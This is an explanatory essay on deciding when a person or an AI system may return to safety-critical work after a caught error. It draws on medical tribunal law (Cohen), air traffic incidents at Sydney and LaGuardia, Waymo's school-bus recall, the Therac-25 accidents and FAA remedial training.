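# Returning a person or an AI system to duty after a caught error

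## The decision and its terms

When a person or machine doing safety-critical work is caught making an error, someone has to decide whether that operator may keep working, within what limits and under whose supervision. Aviation authorities, medical tribunals, railways, nuclear regulators and AI companies all face this decision, mostly with their own rules and vocabularies. Three cases show how much the decision changes with the operator.

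If an air traffic controller lets two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, a supervisor would want to know why the controller missed the conflict and to watch the controller handle similar traffic correctly before the controller takes charge of busy airspace again.

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Before an airliner with such a fault carries passengers again, the manufacturer would have to identify what in the design allowed the error, and show that the changed software no longer makes it and that the change has broken nothing else.

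A robotaxi stops for a school bus, then drives past while the bus's red lights are still flashing. Before the robotaxi drives on school streets again, the company would have to show that its cars now remain stopped at school bus stops in general, not only at those where a camera recorded a violation.

### Terms

Each of these is a caught error, meaning one that someone or something detected, whether or not it did harm. How much harm an error does depends largely on luck, so harm is a poor guide to how bad the error was. For this reason, the Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service's *Fitness to Practise Impairment* (2025), a guidance note for panels that judge British paramedics, physiotherapists and others, tells panels to weigh the risk of harm.

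Return to duty means permission for a person to do the work again, in full or with limits. For a machine, the term is return to service. Remediation is any change that makes the error less likely to recur, whether to the person, the machine or the surroundings (such as a clearer display or a lighter workload). Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the operator. Remediation can succeed without assurance, as when a controller has learned the lesson but has no evidence to show it. A company may also have extensive test results for a repair that does not work. In computer science, *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted", so good service is not enough without grounds for trusting it.

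A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that the defect produces when something triggers it. Under the definition in those slides, a system fails when its service departs from correct service, which can happen because the specification was inadequate. So software can do exactly what its programmers specified and still fail. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie adds a step between fault and failure, which he calls an "error" in a narrower sense than the everyday one used here. A trigger activates the fault, the resulting error spreads through the system, and a failure follows.

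A fault can exist for a long time without causing failures, so an absence of failures is weak evidence that there is no fault. Waymo, the company that runs the robotaxis, traced the school-bus failures to a feature meant to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-vehicle regulator, that feature had been present earlier without causing this behaviour. Cars began to pull away from stopped buses only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users.

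An operator is a person, conventional software, or an AI model. Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can in principle find and read the rule behind a failure. An AI model's behaviour comes from training on data and is stored in a very large number of numerical values (its weights), where there may be no single rule to find.

An operator is often a combination of people and software. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Anyone clearing that operator to return to duty has to clear the software, the assistant, and the way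 the software relies on the assistant.

### The three questions in *Cohen*

English medical law offers a short set of questions for deciding on a return. They come from Silber (2008), in *Cohen v General Medical Council*, a High Court judgment on an appeal by Ronald Cohen, a consultant anaesthetist. In November 2004 Cohen anaesthetised a man who had suffered a stroke about two months earlier. He did not discuss the stroke with the patient or examine him properly for its after-effects, and he kept records that he later accepted were wholly inadequate. After the operation, when the patient's wife feared a second stroke, he neither examined the man for one nor called in a colleague who could. (There had been no second stroke, and nobody criticised the anaesthetic itself.)

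A panel of the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, decided such cases in three stages. It considered whether the alleged facts were true, then whether those facts meant the doctor's fitness to practise was "impaired", and only then what sanction to impose. In 2006 the panel found against Cohen at every stage and put conditions on his registration.

Silber left the factual findings alone and overturned the finding of impairment. The panel had apparently gone straight from misconduct to impairment, as if one followed automatically from the other. An expert witness had called Cohen's errors "easily remediable", but the panel took this up only when it came to choose a sanction. Silber held that it belonged earlier. In judging whether a doctor is impaired, he wrote, it must be highly relevant that:

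1. the conduct is easily remediable;
2. the doctor has in fact remedied it;
3. a repetition is highly unlikely.

Cohen satisfied all three, and the judge replaced the conditions with a warning.

The court said that Cohen had done wrong. The appeal depended on whether his actions in 2004 made him unfit by the time the panel sat. The test is useful outside medicine because, under it, a caught error is a reason to assess fitness but does not by itself decide the result.

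The questions also have a practical order. Assessors need to know what the failing was before they can tell whether it is remediable, and they can't tell whether a remedy has worked until someone has applied it and checked. The chance of repetition depends on both answers and on things the remedy may not have changed, such as staffing or fatigue. An early "no" changes the rest of the decision. Silber's own example was a doctor whose psychiatric problems prevent him from putting the misconduct right. More courses would do little for such a doctor, so the remaining options are to restrict his work or end it.

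A colleague had monitored Cohen's record-keeping for 18 months and called his work "first class", and more than twenty surgeons and anaesthetists had written in his support. Most people would consider this the best available evidence on the third question, but Silber based his conclusion on other grounds. He assumed, without deciding, that an earlier case barred him from using the evidence at the impairment stage, although his preliminary view was that a doctor's conduct after the complaint should count.

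Other regulators adopted the questions, some with changes. GTC Scotland's *Appendix 2* summarises *Cohen* in guidance on cases against teachers, and NISCC's *Guidance for Committees on Impairment* (2020) does much the same for social care workers in Northern Ireland. The Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service asks whether the person has "taken remedial action" and whether the acts are "likely to be repeated". Both tests are easier to satisfy than Silber's, because a person can take action without fixing the problem, and "not likely" is weaker than "highly unlikely", though the same note uses "highly unlikely" in a separate list of questions. Silber's stricter wording is better for decisions about return.

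Even for people, the three questions do not decide a case on their own, as NISCC warns committees. McDonald (2011) reports that the judge in a later case, about a midwife named Grant, pointed out that *Cohen* concerned a single clinical error in an otherwise exemplary career. Grant's conduct was "attitudinal or behavioural" and lasted 20 months. In *Yeong v General Medical Council* (2009), the court held that a doctor's efforts to reform may carry less weight if he violated the professional relationship with a patient than if he made a clinical mistake.

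QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Odoi-Asare v NMC [2014] EWHC 1151 (Admin)*, a barristers' note, describes an appeal that is a harder case for the test. The failing was purely clinical and the registrant had already remedied it, but the High Court accepted that a panel could still find impairment on public-interest grounds alone. So a person who is safe to return can still be kept out because letting the matter pass would damage confidence in the profession. That reason is defensible, but a decision-maker who relies on it ought to say that it is not about safety.

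The questions remain in use. In October 2025, a doctors' tribunal considered insight, remediation and the likelihood of repetition, according to the judgment in *General Medical Council & Anor v Dr Andre J Grajn*. New guidance for these tribunals took effect the following month. According to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Guidance for MPTS Tribunals* (2025), it adds bands of expected outcomes for different types of case, which tribunals apply after rating the doctor's risk to the public as low, medium or high.

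### Where the test fits a machine badly

The answer to "is it remediable?" may be "no" for a person, but it is nearly always "yes" for software, because engineers can change almost any behaviour they can describe. The difficulty is in knowing whether they have changed the right thing. Waymo had its school-bus repair in every affected car by mid-November 2025, yet most of the incidents came after that date, according to the regulator's statement in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

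For people, the answer to the second question depends heavily on insight. The NMC's *Has the concern been addressed?*, guidance from the regulator of British nurses and midwives, starts from the idea that a nurse must recognise a problem before taking effective steps to address it. Decision-makers look at whether the nurse accepts responsibility, understands what went wrong and can explain what to do differently. Conventional software has no such insight. An AI language model can produce a fluent account of its own mistake, but that account is another output of the system under review and may have no bearing on what the model does next time. The nearest substitute is the engineers' understanding of the fault, which is insight held by someone other than the operator.

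The NMC asks for less reassurance after an "isolated lapse", meaning a single clinical incident in an otherwise unblemished career. This is sensible for a person, because years of good work suggest that the bad day was untypical. But software exists in copies that can share a defect. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%, so one car's failure was evidence about the whole fleet. A long clean record is also less reassuring if an update has since changed the software.

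The questions should be asked in the same order for an AI system as for a person, and the last one should be applied just as strictly, but answering them requires different evidence.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

A decision-maker can return an operator who is still unfit, or exclude one who is fit. The two mistakes land on different people.

The people harmed by a wrong return to duty, such as patients, passengers or children crossing a road, usually had no say in the decision. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours. The Austin district said the company had refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In the district's view, its students bore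 the risk while the company worked on a fix.

A wrong exclusion first harms the operator, if the operator is a person. Cohen was suspended and then placed under stringent conditions for a period over errors he had corrected by the time of his hearing. In *Bijl v The General Medical Council* (2001), the Privy Council, then the appeal court for such cases, found it unnecessary to strike off a doctor who had serious failings in his past but some four years later had been able to work without complaint. A machine suffers no hardship when it is taken out of service, though its owner loses income.

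The public can lose as well, if whatever replaces the excluded operator is worse. Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, a figure that Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes. If so, taking the cars off the road would injure some people who will never know it. But this is the company's own number, and it concerns pedestrians in general, so it cannot settle how the cars behave around school buses. (Human drivers are not an impressive yardstick there either. At the Austin stop in January, five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

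The standard of proof for returning an operator to duty depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the operator is still unfit, *U* the loss from returning an unfit operator, and *E* the loss from excluding a fit one. Returning the operator has the lower expected loss when *pU* < (1 − *p*)*E*, or *p* < *E*/(*U* + *E*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must be below one half. If a wrong return is nineteen times as bad, *p* must be below one in twenty. Nobody has exact values for *U* and *E*, but because their ratio differs between jobs, "highly unlikely" cannot mean the same probability for a records clerk and a reactor operator.

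It also leaves out a third option, returning to duty with limits, which is often the best one. Limits reduce *U*, recover part of *E*, and produce evidence about *p*. They can do this even before a repair exists. When Waymo found that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to a later NHTSA recall notice.

### The steps in order

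In practice, the three questions lead to a sequence of six steps. Real cases skip some steps or combine them. Waymo, for example, kept its cars operating near schools while its engineers prepared the repair.

1. **Removal.** Someone with the authority to do so takes the operator off the work, or off the part of it where the error happened.
2. **Finding the cause.** Investigators work out what produced the error, including whatever equipment, workload and other people contributed.
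3. **Repair.** Instructors retrain the person, programmers patch the software (change it to remove the fault), or developers fine-tune the AI model (train it further, which alters its weights), and managers change the surroundings if part of the cause lay there.
4. **Re-testing.** Examiners or test engineers check that the error no longer appears in the conditions that produced it, and that nothing else has got worse.
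5. **Staged return.** The operator goes back to work under limits or observation, which loosen as correct performance accumulates.
6. **Sign-off.** A named person or body accepts the evidence, lifts the remaining limits and states in advance what would take the operator off duty again.

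## Removing the operator or system and finding the cause

A supervisor who learns of an error can take the operator off the work, narrow the operator's duties, or change nothing for the moment. The supervisor often has to choose within minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

### Taking a person off duty

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and employs most of the country's air traffic controllers. Until 2009, it automatically removed controllers from position after an operational error, according to a short report in the magazine Flying. An operational error was the agency's term for letting aircraft come closer together than the minimum distance. In July 2009 the FAA ended this practice and limited removal to cases where it was "deemed necessary", according to the announcement reproduced in State Aviation Journal's *New FAA Safety Culture Reflected in Operational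 Error Reporting*. The FAA said it made the change to avoid disrupting operations.

At the same time, the FAA removed controllers' names from the error reports sent to headquarters, to get better information about errors. Randy Babbitt, then the head of the agency, wanted to leave behind "a culture of blame and punishment" because he thought front-line staff were the best source of reports on what goes wrong. Facilities still knew who had made the error and could still order training or discipline. They also got more time to report most errors, with the deadline moving from four hours to the close of the next business day, according to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009).

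There are still good reasons to remove someone at once. A controller who has just watched two aircraft nearly collide is likely to keep thinking about it while the next pilots call in. The cause of the error, such as illness or exhaustion, may also still be present. And a controller who is off position can promptly take a drug and alcohol test, and give a statement before memories fade and colleagues discuss what happened.

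One argument against removing people after an error is that they will conceal errors if they could lose their place by reporting them. This matters less where errors are detected automatically. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, describe software, nicknamed the "snitch patch", that flagged every loss of separation in the FAA's en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. In towers and approach facilities, errors came to light only if a controller, supervisor or pilot reported them, and the Transportation Department's inspector general worried that many went unreported. So the old rule can't have led controllers to hide many errors in the centres, but it may have done so in the towers.

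Reported operational errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010, according to the inspector general. The increase could mean that controllers had been hiding errors, or that they were making more of them, possibly because some facilities had unusually many trainees at the time.

Removing an operator or system also reduces capacity, and the workplace may have none to spare. On August 9, 2026, the control tower at Sydney Airport began the morning one controller short. Soon after 7:15, a Jetstar aircraft braked sharply to avoid a Qatar Airways Boeing 777 under tow, injuring a cabin crew member. Traveltalk reported that a ground controller and the tug driver had to stand down. The tower covered the gap by combining positions and managing breaks. At 10:04, another controller cleared a Virgin Australia 737 to take off while a Qantas 737 was crossing the same runway,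 according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's preliminary report, *Air traffic control procedural error and runway incursion* (2026). The Virgin crew saw the other aircraft and stopped. The bureau has not linked this second incident to the removal, but it illustrates the staffing risk a manager has to weigh when removing someone.

Taking someone off position also forces a handover, which has its own risk. Schroeder and colleagues report that a relatively high share of errors happened in a controller's first 20 minutes on position.

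A short removal is still the right default when the cause is unknown and a qualified colleague can take over. An hour or a shift off does the operator little harm, and it comes when it is least certain whether the operator is still unfit. So that operators are less likely to hide errors, managers should treat the removal as routine relief, with full pay and no mark on the record. Sydney's managers removed the controllers involved in two taxiing conflicts later that August for the rest of the day. One controller had a high predicted risk of fatigue and the other was well rested. If no colleague is free, a manager can get part of the benefit by moving the controller to a quieter position or seating a second person alongside.

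### Taking software out of service

Replacing an exhausted controller with a rested one removes the problem from that position, but replacing one copy of a program with another does not, because both contain the same fault. The decision to remove a program therefore applies to every copy.

The surest and most expensive option is to stop the whole fleet, as aviation regulators did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Engineers can instead disable only the function that failed, provided the rest of the system works without it and a person or another system is ready to take over its job. They can also limit where the system runs, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving, or roll back to an earlier version, as airlines did with many Airbus A320s in late 2025.

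Each of the less disruptive options depends on knowing something about the fault. A limit protects people only if the failure stays within the excluded area. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is free of the fault, or at least of whatever triggers it. In the school-bus case, the feature behind the failures was already in Waymo's cars before the August 2025 release exposed it. A rollback might have stopped the illegal passing but left the fault in place for a later update to trigger again. So in the first hours, when engineers know least, the broad options are safer, and the company can narrow the restriction as it learns more.

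A company can quickly withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights other people have already downloaded.

### Saving the evidence before changing anything

Some evidence is lost unless somebody saves it soon after the event. Cockpit voice recorders, for example, record over old sound. After the Sydney incident at 10:04, the tower shift manager and a senior colleague decided that nobody needed to report it, because the controller had been working under an instructor, the instructor had caught the conflict, and they believed that the aircraft had not moved. In fact, it had moved at about 2 knots. The ATSB considers that the rules did require a report. It learned of the event four days later from Virgin Australia, and by then the cockpit voice recordings were gone.

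An engineer who patches the software, restarts the computer or clears a log while trying to help may destroy the evidence needed to find out what happened. Before changing anything in conventional software, engineers should save the exact version, its settings, the logs and the inputs it received. For an AI model, they also need the weights, the full instructions and conversation, the results of any outside tools the model used, and the settings that control how randomly it picks its words. Without these, an engineer who later gets a correct answer can't tell whether the fault has gone or the circumstances have changed.

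Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it. They must also assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

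The provider must notify the authorities but does not need to wait for their permission. Because the wording refers to investigations, there is some doubt about whether the duty covers an urgent patch meant only to prevent harm. The provider can avoid this problem by first stopping or restricting the system, which alters nothing inside it, then saving a complete copy and informing the authorities before changing anything.

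### The look-back

A caught error may also have occurred earlier without anyone noticing. A look-back is a check of earlier work by the same person or software version to find other errors and warn anyone who relied on the results.

The clearest rules are those for testing and calibration laboratories. The 2017 edition of their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a procedure for "nonconforming work", which is work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. The laboratory must evaluate how significant the problem is, including its effect on previous results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. Where necessary, it must notify customers and recall work. It must also halt or repeat work, or withhold reports, depending on the risk, and define who may authorise the work to resume.

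If a laboratory finds that a balance reads too heavy, every weighing since the balance last passed an accuracy check is in doubt. If a radiologist misses a tumour because of failing eyesight, the hospital should reread the radiologist's scans back to the last good eye test. If a software release introduced a fault, the system's output is in doubt from that release onward. How far to look depends on the cause, and a momentary slip may call for no look-back at all. Investigators may have to widen the check when they learn more about the cause.

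Software's past behavior is easier to review than a person's, as long as its owner has kept the records. Engineers can search the logs of every copy for the same pattern, including occasions when the fault did no harm. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity in this way in 2026. Employers sometimes choose to keep less information about people's errors. FAA (2010) proposed that controllers applying to work past the mandatory retirement age no longer have to certify five years without an operational error. The proposal followed from the 2009 change, which had removed employees' identities from error reporting. Removing identities may encourage reports, but it makes it harder to see that one person keeps making the same error.

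### What kind of error it was

Many investigators classify human errors using a scheme from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). A slip is a sound plan badly carried out, as when a controller means to say "hold" and says "cross". A lapse is a failure of memory. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intending harm.

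The Sydney incident of August 9 looks like a lapse. The controller had put a paper strip on the board as a reminder that two aircraft would cross the runway. The controller then decided to keep one of them waiting, removed the strip, and forgot that it also stood for the other. A course on runway rules would do little to prevent this kind of error, but using a separate strip for each aircraft might help more.

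Other cases are harder to sort. ATSB's *Air traffic control procedural error and serious runway incursion* (2026) describes how a controller at Sydney took over a position on July 27 after a 25-second briefing. The outgoing controller had said a landing turboprop would roll through to a far exit. The incoming controller assumed it would take a nearer one, and had a Boeing 737 cleared across the runway ahead of it. The two aircraft stopped about 120 metres apart. The incoming controller may have forgotten the briefing, never taken it in, or misjudged what the pilot would do. The main objection to Reason's scheme is that its labels describe thoughts, which investigators mostly have to infer from actions and a frightened person's memory.

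The substitution test, proposed in the 1990s by the pilot and safety researcher Neil Johnston and taken up by Reason, is to ask whether a competent peer with the same training and information would probably have done the same in that situation. This avoids guessing at what the person was thinking. If the peer would have done the same, there is little point in blaming the person or replacing them, because the replacement would make the same error. The main objection is that the test compares people with their peers without establishing whether the peers work safely. If everyone in a workplace skips a check, a person whose skipped check leads to an error will pass. Peers who know how the event ended may also overestimate how well they would have done. When a person passes, the employer therefore has a reason to examine the work, which may need changing before anyone does it again.

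In a just culture, as defined in the EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, an employer does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. People then have less reason to hide ordinary errors. The main objection, made by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, is that someone has to decide which side of the line an act falls on, and the answer depends heavily on who decides. An employer that wrote an impossible roster, for example, has an interest in finding that staff were negligent. A just culture therefore needs a decision-maker with no stake in the result, or at least a right of appeal to such a person.

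The cause decides what happens next, and it is easy to choose a remedy that fits a different cause.

| Cause | What has to change before return | A common wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill or knowledge | The person's ability, through retraining and a skill check | A warning to be more careful |
| Impairment, such as illness or alcohol | The person's health, with medical clearance | More training |
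| Deliberate breach | The person's willingness to follow the rule, and any practice that made the breach normal | Teaching a rule that the person already knows |
| Bad equipment or procedure | The equipment or procedure | Retraining whoever used it last |
| Fatigue | The person's rest, then the roster | A day off followed by the same roster |

A case can belong in several rows. At Sydney on August 17, a controller told a taxiing Virgin Australia aircraft to follow a Qantas aircraft that was about to leave the runway. The captain repeated only the second half of the instruction, and the controller did not notice. According to ATSB's *Taxiing conflict involving Boeing 737, VH-IXJ, and Boeing 737, VH-VZV* (2026), the controller had a high predicted level of fatigue, but equipment in the tower also limited the view of the junction. The controllers' manual also did not explicitly require pilots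 to read back an instruction to follow, and sending the controller home for the day could not have fixed that. ATSB had already identified the gap in the manual after a separate event in Western Australia in June 2025. Airservices Australia, the government agency that employs the controllers, decided in September 2026 to close it from November 26.

### Fatigue at Sydney

The July 27 incident was the first of six near-misses at Sydney in about a month. Five of the ten controllers on duty that morning had a high fatigue rating, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, and in a recorded call the shift manager described this as "a bit insane". The evidence so far is mixed on whether fatigue caused the near-misses.

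The rating is a prediction from the roster and does not measure how tired anyone is. Of the three controllers directly involved on July 27, two had a high rating and the third a medium one. The rosters make that unsurprising, since one of them had a shift ending at 11 p.m. and another starting at 6 a.m. the next day. Yet all three told the ATSB that they had felt alert. The controller in the incident of August 9 reported feeling "extremely tired" without having any elevated rating. So the roster and the person's own account can disagree in both directions, and neither is good enough alone. (People are poor judges of their own tiredness, and after a near-miss they have a reason to say that they felt fine.)

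The July 27 handover took place so that a controller with a high rating could take the rest break the rating called for, a measure against fatigue. The information about the exit was lost at that handover, and the incoming controller had the crossing cleared less than half a minute after the briefing ended. This is a reason to examine the handover procedure, as the investigators are doing, but not an argument against breaks.

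An event on August 18 further weakens the fatigue explanation. ATSB's *Taxiing conflict involving Airbus A321, VH-OGA, and Boeing 737, VH-VXL* (2026) describes a controller who told one crew that they had priority at a junction but did not tell the other crew to give way. This controller had slept about eight hours, had recently been on leave and had no elevated rating. As on the previous day, the tower itself blocked part of the controller's view of the taxiways.

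Fatigue may still have mattered. Two controllers told Reuters that colleagues routinely keep working despite high fatigue ratings, and that short staffing makes it difficult to give them the extra breaks or lighter traffic they should have. Airservices has also been exempt since September 2024 from the rule requiring it to have an approved fatigue management system.

The bureau is still investigating, and its chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, has named combined roles, routine overtime and training during live operations as matters to examine. The Straits Times' *Sydney airport safety lapses spur probe of controller fatigue* reports that the bureau has made no findings yet, including on whether staffing contributed to any of the events. Until the bureau settles that question, a manager deciding whether one of these controllers should return has to treat fatigue as a possible cause and check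 the roster as well as the person.

### Who should have been in the tower at LaGuardia

On March 22, 2026, at 11:37 p.m., an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck on the runway. The collision killed both pilots, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The tower had cleared the truck to cross moments before the jet landed.

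Two controllers were in the tower, the standard number for that shift and time, according to Good Morning America's (2026) report on the investigators' preliminary findings. One was dealing with another aircraft that had declared an emergency, so the other was working both the ground and runway frequencies. AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that the tower's warning system raised no alarm because the emergency vehicles lacked transponders, which would have let the system track them reliably.

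In August the dispute shifted to two controllers whom the FAA moved to fire. They had reportedly gone home before the collision, about an hour before their shift ended (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*). Officials told Reuters that both should have been on duty. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, spoke of "fraud" and of extra work for colleagues (Khaleej Times, 2026, *FAA moves to fire two controllers who left work*). Controllers replied that leaving shortly before the end of a shift, known as an "early shove", had been common for years at many facilities. Others said that colleagues would normally have stayed on such a busy night.

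In NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026), Tom Lintner, a former LaGuardia controller, explained how controllers come to leave early. They work no more than about two hours between breaks, and when the last break runs into the end of the shift, a manager can easily let someone go home. NPR had not confirmed that the two controllers left early. If a manager let them go this way, they might well pass the substitution test, and the finding would implicate the managers and a practice that the FAA had long tolerated. If they left without permission, it was a plain violation.

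Whether the FAA should discipline them is also a separate question from what caused the collision. An employee who leaves without permission has broken a rule whether or not anything happens afterwards. To count the absence as a cause, investigators would have to show that one of the two would probably have taken over a frequency and noticed the truck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet published a probable cause. The dismissals also would not show that the tower is now safe at that hour, since two controllers remain the standard number unless the FAA changes it. Lintner added that the FAA both provides the service and regulates it, which bears on who should judge the case.

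### Finding the cause in a machine

An engineer can put a machine back in the same situation to see whether it fails again, which nobody can do with a person. The engineer loads the saved version and feeds it the saved inputs. If the failure appears, the engineer changes one condition at a time until it stops, and so finds the trigger. If the failure appeared in this test before a patch and no longer does afterward, that is good evidence that the patch worked. The absence of the failure after the patch is very weak evidence if nobody had ever reproduced it.

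Some failures are hard to reproduce. A fault may appear only when two events happen within a fraction of a second, or when an operator types unusually fast. AI models usually have some randomness in their output, so the same request can succeed nine times and fail the tenth. If a model fails once in every hundred attempts on average, ten attempts will show no failure about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Engineers therefore have to measure how often the failure occurs, and a report that they could not reproduce it means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

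One failure can also have several causes. At LaGuardia, the double workload, the missing transponders and the clearance given to the truck are all part of the explanation. Investigators who stop at the first cause they find may fix a real defect but leave the other causes in place. A remaining cause may lie in the system's requirements rather than its code. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, observe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as situations the designers left out.

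### The Therac-25

The accidents that Leveson and Turner investigated were an exception because they did involve coding errors. They are also the clearest example of a machine being returned to service after a repair that addressed the wrong cause.

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with a beam of electrons, or use a far stronger beam to produce X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without them, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had separate hardware devices to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied much more on software. It overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that others have called these accidents the worst in the 35-year history of such machines.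 Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so parts of the story remain incomplete.

The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. AECL told the hospital's physicist that the machine could not have caused it. In July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after a few seconds and its screen indicated that no dose had been given. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened several more times. The patient had received a massive overdose.

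AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the failure. The company suspected one of the small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. It told hospitals to check the turntable by eye before each treatment, then redesigned the switch arrangement and changed the software that read it. In a letter dated September 16, 1985, quoted in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, AECL claimed "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude", meaning that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. But it also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be certain of the cause.

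AECL's figure could not have been right even if the switch had been faulty. Suppose the switch accounted for a share *f* of the risk of an overdose, and the repair made that part of the risk 100,000 times smaller. The fraction of the original risk that remains is (1 − *f*) + *f*/100,000. The machine became about ten times safer if the switch accounted for 90% of the risk, and no safer if it had nothing to do with the overdoses. The figure made sense only if almost nothing else could go wrong. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the company's early hazard analyses ignored the software, and that later ones assumed all software errors were equally likely.

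Hospital staff did not recognize the next accident when it happened. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment. The hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and the company answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed improvement in safety. They recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine.

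On March 21, 1986, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up and corrected it to electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Such messages were frequent and rarely informative, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock, and now felt another. AECL's engineers tested the machine and could not make it fail. The company suggested that the hospital look for an electrical fault, an outside firm found none, and the machine went back into use on April 7. Four days later the same operator got the same message while treating another patient. The first patient died five months after his treatment and the second after three weeks, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

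This time the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. It depended on how fast the operator typed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an experienced operator finished a correction within that time, part of the program did not register it. AECL's engineers had been typing too slowly to see the fault. The older Therac-20 contained the same error, but its hardware protection prevented overdoses, and users noticed only blown fuses.

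AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. In May the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a plan of correction. Hospitals went on using the machines while the company and the agency exchanged drafts. In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received a fatal overdose because of a different fault. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. On every 256th count, the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

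Four of the six overdoses therefore came after the repair that was supposed to have made the machine 100,000 times safer, and at least two different programming faults were involved. Even a perfect fix for the typing fault would not have saved the last patient. In February 1987, AECL announced corrections that included a new circuit. Leveson and Turner describe how it detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works independently of the software, so it can protect a patient from faults that nobody has found yet.

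## Retraining a person and judging whether it worked

When investigators trace an error to something the operator did not know or could not do, the usual remedy is retraining. Retraining can miss the real cause, just as AECL's new switches did. This is harder to notice in a person, because many people who make a serious error don't repeat it soon, even without retraining.

A remedial programme has four parts. The manager first names the deficiency specifically enough for training to address it, such as "misses incorrect readbacks when working two frequencies" rather than "poor situational awareness". Someone then writes a syllabus for that deficiency, including the standard the person has to reach. An instructor teaches the syllabus and certifies in writing that the person reached the standard. The manager also sets a deadline, so that slow progress leads to a decision instead of another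 course.

### The FAA's remedial training for pilots

The FAA started its Compliance Program in 2015. Before that, its inspectors mostly responded to a broken rule by gathering proof for a penalty. They can now resolve many unintentional breaches with a "compliance action", such as on-the-spot correction, counselling or training. *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), the FAA order that governs the programme, lists flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding and diminished skills as causes that suit this approach.

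The pilot must be "willing and able" to comply. The FAA slide presentation *The Compliance Program* (2022) defines a willing pilot as one who acknowledges responsibility, shares information about the cause and promptly corrects the problem. An able pilot has the time and resources to correct it and can meet the standards afterwards. Inspectors must use enforcement for intentional or reckless breaches and for people who fail to complete the corrective action, and may use it for people who repeat a breach.

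Remedial training is one kind of compliance action. Under the FAA's *Remedial Training Guidance and Procedures for Flight Standards Service* (2015), it was open to individual pilots, mechanics and other certificate holders, but not to tower controllers or to people working in airline or charter operations at the time.

The inspector who investigated the breach sends the pilot an offer, which the pilot has 10 days to accept. A second official drafts a syllabus and meets the pilot, normally in person, to discuss the training but not the merits of the case. If they agree, both sign a document that sets out the objective, the syllabus, the standard and a completion date. The pilot then takes the course from an approved instructor and pays for it. The instructor tests the pilot orally and in practice, and certifies the level of proficiency reached in each part. The second official takes no part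 in the teaching or any enforcement, which gives the pilot some reason to speak openly about what went wrong.

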